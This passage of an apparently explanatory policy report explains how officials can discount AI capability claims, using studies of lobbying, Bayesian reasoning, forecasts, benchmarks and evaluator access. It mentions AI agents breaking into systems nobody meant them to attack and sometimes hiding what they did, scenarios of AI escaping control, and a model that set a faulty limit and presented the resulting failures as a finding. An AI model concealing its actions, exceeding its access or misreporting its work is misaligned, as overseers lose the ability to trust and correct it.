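| Agents can break into real systems that nobody meant them to attack | Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google |
| Agents sometimes hide what they have done | Painter's account of the OpenAI test; Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases |
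| AI is speeding up the development of better AI | METR's estimate for one company, on well-specified tasks |
| Far more capable AI would permanently escape human control | Arguments and forecasts |
| It would then kill everyone | Arguments and forecasts |

Two people can accept all the evidence in the table and still disagree widely about the risk of extinction. Suppose both are certain of the first three claims. One gives the fourth a 30 percent chance, and the fifth a 30 percent chance if the fourth is true, which makes the risk 9 percent, close to Hubinger's figure. The other puts both chances at 5 percent, which makes the risk 0.25 percent. Another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would do little to settle their disagreement.

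Waiting would not settle the question either. Suppose an official thinks the true risk over ten years is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. If humanity survives to 2036, the official should still give the higher figure a 47 percent chance of having been right, because survival was likely in both cases. Forecasts about nearer events, such as Hobbhahn's two-year prediction about automated researchers, are more useful for judging forecasters.

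Some proposals in Congress do not depend on the answer. The case for Hawley's liability bill requires only that an agent could damage a hospital or a bank, and the break-ins are strong evidence that one could. The case for banning superintelligence relies much more on the last two claims in the table. Supporters can reasonably argue that even a small chance of extinction justifies a ban, but they cannot estimate that chance from the incidents alone.

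## What studies measure about company influence on policymakers

After the warnings of September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI, but nobody could say how many of them the warnings had persuaded, since some had wanted AI laws for years. Most of the cases so far have this problem because there is no comparable group of policymakers who didn't hear the claim. Researchers can avoid it by randomly choosing which officials receive which message, and they can reduce it by comparing large numbers of documents. But most of their studies measure something other than what officials believe AI can do.

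### An email to every state legislator

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, political scientists Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Their study, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. Every message invited the legislator to a webinar about AI.

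Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control message, and stories raised it by 34 percent. They treat the two as equally effective. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did states that had not yet passed any AI laws.

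These are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 5 percent of offices had engaged with the control message, a 34 percent increase would bring that to 6.7 percent, or fewer than two extra offices in every hundred.

A click shows that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, was curious, but not that the legislator believed the message. A sceptic might click to check a claim that looked wrong. Attending a webinar takes more time and is better evidence of interest, but people also attend talks they disagree with. Every message came from the think tank, so the experiment cannot show whether an AI company would have got more or less attention.

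Stories do not always help either. In trials, lawmakers' offices opened and answered emails about substance use less often when the sender told someone else's story, according to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*. Robert Williams's arrest was also someone else's story, so the different results may come from the topic, the sender or the way the email was written.

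### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture happens when an industry co-opts the rules that are supposed to govern it, so that they put private interests ahead of the public's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how this might happen in American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing which issues officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named industry influence over academic research, and nine named information management. Seven named the media, and seven named officials' deference to people of high status.

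The interviews are a good source of hypotheses, but they don't measure influence. Fifteen experts named agenda-setting and seven named the media, but this doesn't show that agenda-setting is twice as powerful, since it could simply be easier to notice. Wei and colleagues also regard industry participation as an important part of making policy, so a company's involvement is not enough to establish capture.

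A rule that matches what a company asked for doesn't show that the company influenced it, a point the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has made about regulation in general. For example, Anthropic asked Congress in December 2025 for government testing of AI models, and the following June President Trump ordered a voluntary testing scheme. The company may have persuaded officials, but by then the British tests of Mythos had also given them a good reason to want such a scheme.

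To establish capture, a researcher would need evidence that the company's efforts changed the rule and that the change left the public worse off. AI companies disagree with one another, so almost any rule will match what one of them wanted, even if that company had no influence on it. Researchers can also miss real influence, because a company can lose its public fight against a bill after quietly getting the strongest clause removed.

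People also disagree about which claims make capture more likely. Critics of the industry tend to worry about promises and voluntary standards. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that alarm about a new technology pushes lawmakers towards controls, which industry lobbyists and experts can then shape to their own advantage. Both can happen, and showing either requires the same evidence of what the companies changed.

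Some of the evidence about companies' efforts to influence policymakers comes from lobbying records. In federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. The forms list the issues a company raised but not how much it spent on each, and they don't show whether anyone in government changed their mind.

### Who brings evidence to federal agencies

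American agencies generally have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and they must consider them. The comments give researchers a written record of what companies told the government, which they can use to test one route to regulatory capture. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this route information capture. In this account, well-resourced companies gain an advantage by sending regulators so much technical material that others cannot compete.

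Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets about AI. (A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information.) They dropped comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and a statistical model to compare groups at the same comment length. The table shows the results for a comment of typical length.

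| Who commented | Citations relative to business | Estimated citations |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |

In their comments, universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. If companies were using comments to overwhelm regulators with studies, we would expect businesses to cite research more often than universities. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone show little sign of information capture.

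That is a fair reading of the citations, but companies could still gain an advantage in several other ways. Wagner's argument is partly about volume, which the comparison excludes by holding length constant. Businesses submitted 709 comments, more than any other group, and an official has to read all of them. Citations are also a poor measure of information that only a company has. An AI laboratory's own error rates, reported in a comment, could be the most influential evidence in the docket, yet the laboratory might have no outside source to cite for them.

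Adjusted for length, trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government sources more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies leave some of this work to their associations, although some of the associations and coalitions may represent other interests.

Many kinds of commenters cited their own work, not just companies. About 56 percent of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Those 38 were thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so an official who discounted only companies' self-citations would miss most of the commenters who cited themselves most.

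The group that seems to dominate the comments depends on which comments a researcher keeps. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted all 326 comments on a 2024 American request about AI models whose weights anyone can download. Individuals sent 74 percent of them and firms 9 percent. Businesses sent the most comments in Tran's collection, largely because the two-page rule had removed more than 8,000 comments from individuals. Neither count measures influence. Aaronson and Moreno found that officials in the United States, Australia and Colombia did not appear responsive to what the few participants told them.

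Research on other kinds of regulation is divided about whether comments matter. Tran and colleagues describe earlier work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence. But they also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments, especially from well-resourced groups, to protect a rule in court. The government's explanation of a rule could therefore cite a company repeatedly even if the company's comments didn't change the rule.

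### What senators repeated at six hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, compared what witnesses claimed with what senators said next in six Senate hearings on AI oversight. The hearings took place in 2023 and 2024 and included about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped the statements by theme and found three ideas that both industry witnesses and senators used often: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

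The most useful finding is that senators often dropped the witnesses' qualifications. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". The House committee that wrote to Anthropic about the 2025 espionage campaign also left out some of the company's caveats, so claims may often become stronger this way.

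Leach's evidence that the ideas came from the industry is weaker. One example pairs William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", with Senator Cory Booker, who used the same cliché. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, four months later, so Booker cannot have got it from Dally's testimony. The largest promise Leach quotes, that human-level AI would have a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development.

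Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives. But 21 people testified, so ten would be just under half, although some of the professors also had industry ties. The study has no record of what the senators believed before the hearings, so it cannot show that the testimony changed their views. Leach also assumes that AI will never live up to the industry's promises, which transcripts cannot establish.

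### How newspapers present AI

According to earlier research described in *Which information do politicians pay attention to?* (2024), politicians learn about problems from four kinds of information: news stories, public concern, the attention of rival parties and statistics. A company can therefore reach an official through a journalist as well as through a lobbyist.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 46 percent stressed AI's benefits and 37 percent its costs. Few described AI in terms of revolution or breakthrough, and such language was usually limited to a sentence or two connected with someone from the industry. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common.

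The tone of the articles varied greatly with whom the journalist quoted. The researchers counted people as invested if they were developing or selling the AI product in the article, and this included university scientists working on their own systems.

| Sources cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
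| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Calling one critic may lead a journalist to write a more balanced article, but the choice of story could also explain much of the pattern. Reporters call the maker about a product launch and a civil rights lawyer about a wrongful arrest, and they probably know roughly what the article will be about before they call. The newspaper matters too, since *The Wall Street Journal* stressed benefits in 58 percent of its articles, twice the share in *The Washington Post*. To isolate the effect of the sources, a study would have to compare articles about the same product in the same newspaper.

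Tone also differs from accuracy, since a favourable article about a system that works well is correct. The articles predate ChatGPT, after which coverage rose sharply. The finding that newspapers mostly avoided hype applies to that one year, when AI was getting less attention than in 2019.

### What officers trust, and the missing experiment

Surveys of officials usually ask for their opinions without testing where those opinions came from. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found both optimism and pessimism among local officials, whose approval depended heavily on how AI would be used. *How new issues become polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators, fewer than 2 percent of the total, to study whether AI is becoming a partisan issue.

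Experiments with military officers bear more directly on autonomy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 West Point cadets identify a target in an imagined scenario. Each cadet then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. This method shows when people follow advice, so it is better than asking whether they trust AI. The cadets were less likely than 702 members of the public of similar age and education to rely too heavily on the algorithm or reject it too readily.

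That result is somewhat at odds with MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which people who use a technology are more certain about it than outsiders are. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and its limits, which may partly explain the result. The cadets also had no particular system to defend, unlike an official who has already bought one. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the public took the survey earlier, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the groups.

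In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. The officers judged descriptions of military AI in which nine features varied at random, covering how the military would use the system, what would result and who would oversee it (Lushenko, *Trust but verify*, Modern War Institute). They trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success, which suggests that they don't simply defer to machines.

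Neither experiment varied who vouched for the system. A researcher could test whether officers give a company's claims special weight by telling them that a drone had picked the right target in 94 of 100 trials, and attributing the result at random to the manufacturer, an army test unit or a university. Officers who trusted all three equally would be failing to discount the seller's claim, while officers who ignored the manufacturer's figure altogether might be discounting it too much.

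Suppose half the officers who read the manufacturer's claim would approve a purchase, compared with 60 percent of those who read the army's. Such an experiment would need about 385 officers in each group, or more than 1,100 for all three, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. With West Point's 236 cadets split into two groups of 118, a researcher could reliably detect only a gap of about 18 percentage points or more.

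### Access, attention, belief and decision

Studies of influence measure four things: whether someone gets a meeting (access), whether an official looks at a message (attention), what the official says they think (stated belief), and what the official does (decision). Researchers have run experiments on all four, but mostly on topics other than AI.

50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by an education campaign group, reports that donors and constituents find it easier to get meetings with elected officials. Large AI companies and their executives can be both. But a meeting might not change an official's position, and its setting seems to matter. In an experiment summarised in Climate Advocacy Lab's *Audience*, legislators whom a lobbyist met socially were more likely to side with the lobbyist's group than those the lobbyist met in their offices or did not contact. The effect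 was strongest among legislators who already shared the group's ideology.

Information can also change what officials say they think. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), the political scientist Nathan Lee presented state and local policymakers with established expert findings, and their stated views moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. Adam Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a Southern state legislature and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them at random, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Random assignment can separate the effect of a briefing from a legislator's existing interest in a bill. However, Zelizer was working for a caucus of the legislators' own colleagues, and legislators may be warier of a company selling software.

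Decisions are harder to study, but outside messages can affect them too. Bergan, in *Contacting your legislator?*, estimated that emails from constituents raised New Hampshire legislators' support for smoke-free workplace bills by 20 percentage points on critical votes. The emails may have worked by showing legislators what their voters wanted, without teaching them anything new about smoking.

| What a study measures | Tested by experiment | Tested on AI |
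|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, for donors and constituents | No |
| Attention | Yes | Yes, with messages from a think tank |
| Stated belief | Yes, with expert findings | Partly, through officers' trust in described systems |
| Decision | Yes, with emails from voters | Only in the cadets' imagined targeting task |

None of these experiments tracks a company's claim about autonomy from the first meeting to a vote or a purchase. The evidence for that whole path comes from individual cases. The Treasury's warning to the banks about Mythos is one of the strongest, because it came before any independent test was public. The Pentagon's drone orders are weaker evidence, since buyers may have seen private test results.

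Even a complete record of an official's beliefs might not explain what the official decides. George Keyworth doubted the claims for the X-ray laser but still backed funding for its tests, so he would have appeared as a sceptic in a survey and as a supporter in a study of budgets.

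## How to discount a capability claim

Keyworth's position was consistent, because how far to believe a claim and what to do about it are separate questions. Discounting means adjusting one's confidence in a claim to account for the claimant's incentives, past record and evidence. An official can do this on one sheet of paper with rough numbers, which also help colleagues see where they disagree.

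### Putting numbers on a vendor's word

An official first has to write out the full claim, including the task, the share of its steps the system does, the conditions, the supervision and the reliability, because "90 percent of the work" is too vague for anyone to judge how likely it is to be true. For the invented visa agent, the full claim might be that it can decide tourist visas from complete applications in English, with no officer checking, and that experienced officers would agree with at least 97 of every 100 decisions.

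Suppose the official gives this a 20 percent chance before the vendor says anything. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change that estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if it is false)

A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A vendor whose agent works will say so perhaps 95 percent of the time, and one whose agent doesn't work may still say so perhaps 60 percent of the time. The claim therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6, which raises the chance from 20 to about 28 percent.

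The ministry then pays an outside laboratory for a test that passes 80 percent of agents that work and 10 percent of agents that don't. A pass multiplies the odds that the agent works by eight and raises the probability to about 76 percent. A failure would have cut the probability to about 8 percent.

These inputs are guesses, and the result depends a good deal on the starting estimate. After the same claim and pass, a colleague who started at 5 percent would reach 40 percent, while one who started at 50 percent would reach 93 percent. A second pass, on a test that does not share the first one's faults, would raise their estimates to 84 and 99 percent.

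The rule also helps avoid counting the same evidence twice. In its letter about the espionage campaign, the House committee cited Anthropic's report in eleven footnotes, but the report is still one piece of evidence. A newspaper that repeats a vendor's figure without checking it would have printed the figure whether or not it was true, so the article doesn't change the odds that the figure is true.

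### How much cheap talk can convey

The 60 percent in the example depends on what the vendor gains from being believed. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert with a stake in the listener's decision can communicate through "cheap talk", meaning claims that carry no penalty and that the listener cannot check.

Suppose the visa agent can safely decide some share of applications, and every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The vendor knows the share. The ministry wants to hand over that share, and the vendor wants it to hand over 10 percentage points more. If the ministry believed exact figures, the vendor would overstate the share by 10 points. The ministry would learn to subtract 10, the vendor would add more, and soon the ministry could no longer learn anything about the share from an exact figure.

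Two vague messages can still be credible, though. Suppose the vendor calls its agent "limited" if it can handle less than 30 percent of applications and "capable" if it can handle more. The ministry then hands over the midpoint of the range, which is 15 percent of applications for "limited" and 65 percent for "capable". A vendor whose agent can handle exactly 30 percent would like the ministry to hand over 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Vendors with better agents prefer "capable" and those with worse ones prefer "limited", so neither group has a reason to lie about which range its agent falls in.

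The vendor can convey less as its interests diverge from the ministry's. Once the vendor wants the ministry to hand over 25 points too much, no message is credible. An official should ask how far the vendor's preferred decision is from the ministry's. A vendor on a fixed fee who must pay for every wrong decision has interests close to the ministry's, while one who earns a fee per application does not.

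The model assumes that the vendor knows the truth and that the ministry knows the vendor's bias. But real executives may believe their own exaggerations, in which case a listener looking for signs of lying will find none.

### What silence means

Some statements are harder to fake, such as a signed test report that the buyer can check. A vendor can still withhold the report, but the economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why withholding it may not work.

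Suppose four vendors have measured their agents' accuracy at 99, 97, 90 and 80 percent. If none of them publishes, a buyer who knows the four scores but not which vendor earned which will assume that each agent's accuracy is the average, 91.5 percent. The two best vendors then gain by publishing. The buyer now assumes that the remaining two average 85 percent, so the vendor at 90 percent publishes too. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and the buyer can infer that its score is the lowest.

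This fails when the buyer doesn't know whether the vendor has a result to hide. Suppose half of all agents are good and every vendor with a good result publishes it. If 80 percent of vendors have run the test, an agent whose vendor stays silent has only a 17 percent chance of being good. If 20 percent have run it, the chance is 44 percent. The official can reduce this uncertainty by asking whether the vendor has measured the error rate and, if so, what it was. Lying in a written answer is riskier for a vendor than leaving a number out of a brochure.

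Palmer Luckey gave the value of the targets that Altius drones had destroyed but not the drones' hit rate. Anduril, which makes the drones, had probably collected at least some hit rates, so the omission should count somewhat against the drone. An omission is much weaker evidence when nobody has measured the thing in question, such as the chance that future AI escapes control. Vendors may also have a good reason to withhold information, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos and kept back software flaws that had not been repaired.

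### Making false claims expensive

The threat of a penalty turns a vendor's claim into a costly signal. Suppose that in the visa example the threat halved the chance of a false claim, from 60 to 30 percent. The vendor's word alone would then raise the official's estimate from 20 percent to 44 percent, rather than to 28 percent.

A company that sells shares to the American public has to file an S-1. If the filing contains a materially false statement, investors who lose money can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. In October 2026, LeMagIT reported on Anthropic's S-1 under the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90 percent of Claude's code is now written by Claude." Because of this liability, the figure deserves more weight in an S-1 than in a speech. But the liability only covers claims specific enough to be false,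 and it is arguable whether "written by Claude" includes code that Claude drafted and an engineer then rewrote.

American regulators have also punished false claims about AI, and several of their cases concerned autonomy:

- In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.
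- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its voice system for drive-through restaurants. The company claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine.
- In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had told investors that AI completed the purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it and the true automation rate was effectively zero.
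- The same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. On general text it was right 53 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss, because its developers had trained it on academic writing.

A long-standing FTC rule requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. An official can ask a vendor for that basis, and a vendor that has followed the law should have it on file.

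The fines are small, however. If regulators catch one false claim in ten and fine the vendor $225,000, the amount Delphia paid, the expected fine is $22,500. A vendor who thought only of the money would therefore lie to win a contract worth $5 million in profit. Criminal charges like those against Nate's founder are a stronger deterrent, but they are rare.

In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena gives the agency a chance to compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote to one another, though it isn't evidence that the company lied. The prospect of such a comparison may make other vendors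 more careful.

### Starting from past records

The 20 percent starting point can come from the results of similar projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended starting with those results, whereas most people start with the details of the project in front of them, such as its engineers, design and schedule. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed this recommendation into a method called reference-class forecasting. A forecaster collects similar past projects, checks how they turned out, and departs from that record only for a specific reason.

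If a ministry finds twelve comparable claims from software vendors and three held up after delivery, 25 percent is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that a new claim will hold up. When there are very few past cases, Laplace's rule avoids extreme estimates by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. If there were only two past claims and both failed, the estimate would be one in four, not zero.

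The British Treasury's guidance for public projects includes such corrections. The figures come from a 2002 review of 50 large public projects by the consultants Mott MacDonald. The table gives the percentage that planners should add to their estimates.

| Type of project | Add to cost | Add to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
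| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 10–200% | 10–54% |

Planners start at the upper figure and move down as they show they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns. A visa agent budgeted at £10 million over 24 months would start at £30 million and 37 months. The projects are old and the range for software is very wide, but the width is itself informative. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier later studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27 percent, but one project in six overran by 200 percent on average. A ministry that added 27 percent to every budget would therefore still be badly short on some projects.

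An official can discount a capability claim according to the system's technology readiness level, on a scale devised by NASA that now runs from 1 to 9. At level 4, parts of the system work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, at level 7 it works where people will actually use it, and at level 9 the finished system has done the real job. In 2005 GAO found that research and development costs had grown by an average of 9 percent in American weapons programmes that had started development with mature technologies, and 41 percent in those that had not. Some of that gap may exist because the most ambitious programmes are harder in every way, but an official can still treat immature technology as a warning.

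The scale works less well for AI than for radar. A radar that reaches level 9 stays there, but a vendor may replace the model behind an agent every few months, and each replacement needs at least some new testing. A single model can also be at level 9 for drafting letters and level 4 for deciding appeals, so officials should grade the system for each task they want it to do.

### Scoring executives' forecasts

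The same approach works for people who make predictions. The table lists some well-known forecasts about AI by company leaders, plus one that Anthropic gave the White House in writing.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human "next year" | No agreed measure; Musk has since moved the date to 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Companies did use agents in 2025; "materially" is too vague to score |
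| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | Late, even at Amodei's own company |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI will match Nobel laureates in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman, June 2025: 2026 will likely bring systems that can produce novel insights | Correct |

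Altman's last forecast has good support from mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best earlier bound was 240.

Amodei's forecast about code is the most instructive because the company later published figures. In March 2025 he forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within six months. A month later, Microsoft's chief executive said that AI had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in his company's projects. In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90 percent forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. But in June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own development. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) gave the report's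 main figure, which was that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from low single digits in February 2025. Unless the two statements used different measures, Amodei's claim was at least seven months ahead of the company's own count.

The company had reached 90 percent by its autumn filing. The forecast therefore took between 14 and 19 months to come true at Anthropic, which had strong reason to use Claude. That was two to three times as long as Amodei had allowed. The forecast was wrong about the whole industry's code by September 2025, but someone who dismissed it that September would have missed a rise from almost nothing to 80 percent in fifteen months.

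The share of code that Claude writes also doesn't show whether people are writing less. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If Claude wrote 80 percent of it, people wrote the other 20 percent, or 1.6 times the old total. If Claude wrote 90 percent, people wrote 0.8 times the old total. So the engineers may have been writing about as much code as before while Claude added much more. Anthropic did not claim that having Claude write 80 percent of the code meant 80 percent fewer programmers.

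Multiplying executives' deadlines by two or three would be a crude correction, because those deadlines, like the famous forecasts about driverless cars, are not a fair sample, and lateness varies. The timeline Google hoped for in 2015 ran over by only about 25%. A ministry would do better to keep its own list of what each vendor promised it, with the date and the measure, and to check the list before renewing a contract.

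Forecasters with nothing to sell have often made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts on AI and its risks gave 8.6 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. Such forecasts are commonly graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters scored 0.95 on that question and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

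### When benchmarks and work disagree

Vendors usually support their claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A benchmark is better evidence than a speech, but it can make a system look more or less capable than it is.

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent. Epoch AI had revised the problems by then, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the revisions don't explain a rise of that size. An official who treated the 5 percent as a lasting limit would have been badly wrong.

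OpenAI's announcement also shows how high scores can mislead. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that models might have seen those flaws during training, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39 percent on that version. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent on the old flaws and 5.5 percent on the new ones. The old test therefore made both models look better at exploiting new flaws than they were. It also greatly understated the improvement between them, which looked modest on the old flaws but was sevenfold on the new ones. The newer flaws may have been harder, which would explain part of the difference between the two tests.

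Test settings also affect scores. OpenAI disclosed that it reported each model's best score at any effort level and changed two settings for one of Astra's most impressive results. A ministry that runs Astra on ordinary settings should expect somewhat weaker results.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models some of the jobs that Epoch AI's staff do, such as planning research and designing charts, to find out how well benchmarks predict useful work. They graded the results by the standard they apply to employees, with 100 percent meaning that the organisation could hand the job over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65 percent.

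Models that met 65 percent of the requirements may have met the easier ones and missed the harder ones, so the score does not put them two-thirds of the way to replacing anyone. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not produce an answer, then reported those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted the report would have learned something false. Work that meets 65 percent of the requirements can be worse than no work, because somebody has to find the mistakes.

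A month later, Hong tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But on the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, a gap that a buyer relying on the index would have missed.

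A single overall score can hide differences among the benchmarks it combines. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the model beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Tests of real work also disagree with one another. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, built 206 tasks with specialist firms in fields such as law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. They deliberately left out government work because they wanted fields where the best models would be worth the most money. A ministry cannot choose an agent for visa files from either ranking. It would have to do as Epoch AI recommends and pick tasks that its own staff do regularly, try the models on them, and repeat the exercise as the models improve.

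Repetition matters because results from real work also go out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, to a standard a paying client would accept. At its release, the best agent managed 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Fable 5, or roughly 38 of the 240 projects instead of 6. Better software around the models accounts for some of the gain. In November 2026, a reader commenting on Epoch AI's article still gave 2.5 percent as the best agent's result.

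Testers can make progress look slower than it is by removing tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping the task keeps the test useful for telling models apart, but it also means the 65 percent average leaves out the clearest success.

### What evaluators inside the laboratories may see and publish

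Outsiders cannot test some claims, such as how fast a laboratory is improving its own models. The best available check is to let independent evaluators in. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wanted them to be expert and independent, which meant, among other things, owning no shares in the company they evaluate.

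Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. It cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to black out certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's progress took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times but reported a wide margin of error, and would not have been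 surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, so readers could not see it.

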